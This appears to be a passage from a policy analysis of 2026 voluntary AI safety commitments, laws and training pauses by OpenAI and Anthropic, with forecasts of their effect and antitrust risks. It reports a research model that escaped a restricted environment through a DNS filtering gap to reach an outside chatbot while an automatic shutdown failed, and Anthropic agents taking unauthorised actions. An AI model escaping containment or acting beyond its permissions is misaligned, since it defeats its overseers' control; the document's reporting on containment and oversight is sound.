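In June, three months before the accord, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposite parties, circulated a draft AI bill. In July, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight whose full title mentions independent evaluation and reporting. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. The accord falls well short of that model because it lets each company set its own standards.

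### Whether pledges prepare law

Voluntary practice has shaped later law several times. Three months after the first 2023 commitments, President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their safety tests and the security of their weights. The order turned parts of two voluntary promises into duties. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California later used the same threshold in SB 53.

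California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming law. The legislature found that major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported well enough. The law made the frameworks compulsory for large developers. The existing frameworks gave legislators terms to use and a rough idea of the cost, and made it hard for companies to argue that the law was unworkable. New York later amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law more closely.

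Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, companies should write a framework, define tiers of risk in advance and decide what to do when a model approaches one, much as companies promised at Seoul. Existing frameworks helped the drafters, but the chapter also normally calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, which is more than most companies had done voluntarily.

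Companies may then support wider laws. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, as Khan (2026) explains in an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI had followed its own framework first voluntarily and then under California's law. It was now asking Congress to apply similar rules nationwide. A company that already pays for a practice has good reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. It may also hope that a federal law will stop states from demanding more.

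Laws based on voluntary practice can have the same weaknesses. SB 53 sets no minimum for how good a framework must be, partly because it builds on documents that companies wrote for themselves. Waiting for companies to agree to audits led to a later and weaker commitment. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits from January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In September 2026 all three promised to hire auditors, but they face no penalty if they don't.

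Illinois has meanwhile passed a law that will require annual audits from 2028, so on audits the accord follows legislation more than it prepares the way for it. The accord may be most useful as a year of practice. If the companies published the standards their auditors used, the hours the work took and the problems it found, Illinois could write better rules and other legislatures could copy them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered. Published audits would help both supporters and opponents of a law to answer them.

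The Dumfries House Principles, also from December 2026, are one more voluntary statement on AI. Legislators will learn more from one completed audit than from another list of principles.

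## Voluntary delays in training and release

A delay usually hurts a company more than publishing a framework or hiring an auditor does, because its competitors keep working while it waits. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped or postponed some of their most advanced work in 2026. No law required either company to wait, and in February Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause. Both companies continued some of their research during the delays.

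### What stopped and what continued

| Delay | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and early signs that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Tougher research environments and wider monitoring |
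| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet from a restricted environment | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and running them with tools | Work on less capable models | OpenAI validates its fixes and finishes further adversarial testing |
| Anthropic, release pause announced 30 November | Misuse classifiers below the standard it wanted | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Better classifiers |
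| Anthropic, November to at least January | A decision to require better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Anthropic, 14 days after training each new frontier model | Concern that AI could speed up its own development too much | Use of that model for capabilities research | The same research with older models | The 14 days pass |

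The pause OpenAI announced in August was the first time it had stopped any development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. But it released Astra 16 days after the announcement, so the pause can't have kept customers waiting long.

The September pause followed a smaller incident than the one in July. A research model was trying to answer a question in an environment meant to keep it off the internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used the gap to consult an outside chatbot (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours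 before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with improved alignment.

Anthropic also paused some work that summer, after disclosing in July that its agents had taken unauthorised actions. It suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The public learned of this on 1 September. In mid-August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement may be consistent with the pause, which covered only part of the training, but it gave readers no hint that any training had been paused.

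Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's other three delays in his essay of 30 November. He postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text before the company trains it for particular kinds of work. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. OpenAI paused internal use of another new model and rebuilt its safeguards.

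### Waiting for a safeguard or slowing the field

A company may delay because a particular safeguard isn't ready, or because it thinks the whole field is moving too fast. Anthropic's release pause is the clearest example of waiting for a safeguard. Better classifiers should make the eventual model harder to misuse even if no rival slows down, so the delay is worthwhile if the classifiers improve enough, almost regardless of its effect on the general pace of AI.

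Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to limit speed, and the company describes it as an experiment. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days required by law, which he calls "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Fourteen days might be enough for some extra tests, but the wait ends on schedule whatever the results.

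The pretraining delay combines two aims, improving safety and slowing the field. Amodei says it is mainly meant to improve the security of the model weights and the quality of alignment, but he announced it under the heading of pacing the frontier. The delay should be judged by how much harder the weights are to steal in January than they were in November if the aim is better security, and by how much later dangerous AI arrives if the aim is to slow the field.

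People who favour a slowdown disagree about which kind. Amodei prefers to block training or deployment until safeguards catch up, because that would give companies a reason to build safeguards faster. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, prefer to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, because they worry that a company can too easily persuade itself that a safeguard is good enough. Amodei's approach gives better incentives if someone independent judges the safeguards, but in all of the 2026 delays the company judged its own.

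### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The group's model simulates a feedback loop in which people and AI systems use computing power to run experiments and develop better algorithms. Better algorithms and larger training runs produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different assumptions, with and without a delay, and compare the dates at which AI reaches a given level. The results vary widely, and the median is the middle one.

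Lifland's crucial assumption is that Anthropic keeps doing research during the delay, as Amodei says it will. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. If the postponed model would make research 10 percent faster than the current one does, and it arrives 42 days late, the company loses the extra 10 percent for 42 days, or 4.2 days of work at its present speed.

The company can also use the computing power it had reserved for pretraining to run smaller experiments. If these speed up research by 4 percent, the loss shrinks to

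42 × (10% − 4%) ≈ 2.5 days of work.

Once the new model arrives, the company does 1.1 days of work each day, so it reaches every later milestone about 2.3 days late (2.5 ÷ 1.1). If it had stopped all its research instead, it would have been the full 42 days late.

If the postponed model instead made research 50 percent faster, the same calculation would give a delay of about 13 days. The calculation also assumes that the danger is several models away. If the next model were the dangerous one, postponing its training would delay the danger by most of the six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". That can be true of the next model's launch date even if AI progress as a whole is delayed by only a few days.

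Competitors also limit what one company's delay can achieve. Suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability on day 300 and a rival would reach it on day 320. If Anthropic stopped everything for 42 days, it would reach the capability on day 342, but the rival would still reach it on day 320, so the world would gain only 20 days.

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of other measures too.

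| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| A 15 percent cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

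A two-week wait has more effect than a six-week delay because the company repeats it. Its research always relies on a slightly older AI model, and the lost time accumulates as AI takes over more of the work. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These delays are modest because the older AI model is only slightly worse. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also assumes that companies apply the wait to every incremental improvement from January 2027, which Lifland calls generous.

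Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days for each generation of Claude almost laughably small. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If there are six more generations, the waits would delay progress by at most 84 days, even if all capabilities research stopped during each one.

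These estimates come from people who want a much longer slowdown, and nobody can test the model against a past intelligence explosion, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence. The reasoning behind them is more reliable. Postponing one training run does little to slow a company that keeps its researchers and computers busy. The cap in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) has a much larger effect because it limits the research itself. Larsen and Dean admit that even a year would probably be too short to make AI safe, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

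### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI used its August pause to harden its research environments, have people attack them, and extend its monitoring. A month later, a model escaped through the DNS gap and the automatic shutdown failed. The work may have prevented other escapes, but two weeks was not enough to secure the environments.

The September pause produced clearer results. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI also began searching its research systems for other ways a model might escape. During the pause, it published guidelines saying that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would make safety checks routine, so they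 would no longer happen only after something went wrong.

By 18 November, OpenAI had described a fuller system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to customers. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Models have no live internet access during training, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

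Thirty-five seconds is a real improvement on two and a half hours, but the two figures measure different things. The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system gives the order to stop. In September, the alert came quickly and an employee saw it soon after, but a long wait followed. OpenAI could show that it had solved the problem by publishing how long its drills take from the first alert to a complete stop.

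In late October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research reported several new flaws in its internal systems, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's condition for resuming was sensible and more specific than Anthropic's, but OpenAI itself decided when it had met the condition, and it evidently hadn't found every flaw.

It is too early to assess Anthropic's work. Rojas reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens indefinitely. Six weeks of safety work by 100 people equals about twelve years of work by one person. They could do far more if they stayed in those jobs after January, so the transfer may matter more than the delay.

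Anthropic hasn't published a test that its security and alignment must pass before pretraining begins. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. It could have named a few required results in advance, such as fixing every serious weakness found in an outside attack on its weight storage. Without such criteria, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic resumed because it had finished the work or because it no longer wanted to wait.

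### How outsiders could tell a pause from a gap in the schedule

Release delays are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a new model is on sale. But outsiders don't know what a company would otherwise have released. Anthropic launched two models on 9 November, three weeks before announcing that it had paused general release of new frontier models.

Training delays are much harder to verify than release delays. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI didn't answer questions about when its two-week August slowdown began. It resumed frontier training on 1 October, but the news reports about this are dated 23 October. OpenAI's account of the September incident gives useful times, though these come from the company's own records.

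Anthropic never made the start date of its pretraining run public, so nobody outside the company could have noticed that it was late. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably reveal it. The chance of a leak is some protection, but a gap in a training schedule can be partly natural and partly deliberate, and even staff may disagree about how much of it was deliberate.

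A pause can also have commercial advantages. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company in that position can use chips freed from training to serve paying customers. This makes it hard to judge how much a company gives up by pausing, though OpenAI's safety reasons could still be true and the September pause had an obvious trigger.

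Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers. If it paused pretraining and the capabilities share fell to 30 percent, the slowdown would be real, but if the share stayed at 64 percent, the company would only have shifted computing power to other capabilities research. Evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI could make a simpler check now by confirming when a run stopped, what the computers were used for instead, and which safeguards were in place when the run restarted.

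### The legal risk of pausing together

Delaying together would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole field. Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman had told staff at a meeting about the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause.

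American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on such a pause. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors agreeing to limit what they produce. A good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. AI companies that agreed to hold back better models for safety's sake would face much the same objection.

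On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show an agreement. Companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately, and they may jointly lobby for a law. The pauses described here look separate, since they had different triggers and dates, and in August OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether a pause was necessary. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

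Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one, and OpenAI wrote in September that it would develop voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support". Each has a point, because the need for a waiver depends on what the companies want to discuss. They can warn one another about a way out of a test environment without limiting what anybody sells, but an agreement that nobody will train a stronger model before March would limit it.

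OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something close to the second kind of agreement. Developers would commit to common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and not exceed them until people could better understand and monitor AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing down, because companies could game the measure and make progress outside pretraining. Competitors would also find it hard to adopt the limits by private agreement without legal protection.

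In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued similar guidance, stating that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A statement on sharing AI incidents and test methods would take little effort and could come quickly. But guidance wouldn't stop private plaintiffs, who brought the September case, from suing, so companies that wanted to pause together would still need a law or a government order.

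### Whether delay hands the lead to less careful rivals

Amodei opposes stopping altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. A delay could also lose Anthropic customers. Rojas notes that it sells mainly to businesses that plan around its releases, while OpenAI and Google keep updating their models frequently.

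A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the argument with numbers. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when a careful company develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance when its rivals do, then the careful company makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. Other assumptions can reverse that conclusion, as the earlier example of a lone pause showed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company trying to lead by example also encourages everyone else to race. He agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland would go much further and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.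 He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so voluntary delays by one country's companies could never be enough.

The risk of losing the lead is a much stronger argument against a one-year pause than a six-week one. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's delay slows AI development by only two or three days, it also gives a reckless rival little chance to gain ground. The company may lose some sales while its research position barely changes. In exchange, it gets six weeks to protect its weights before training a model that will be more valuable to steal.

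The argument is harder to dismiss when a safeguard takes longer than the company expected. In January, Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. If they aren't, it has promised to wait longer, this time with public shareholders and no assurance that anyone else will wait too.
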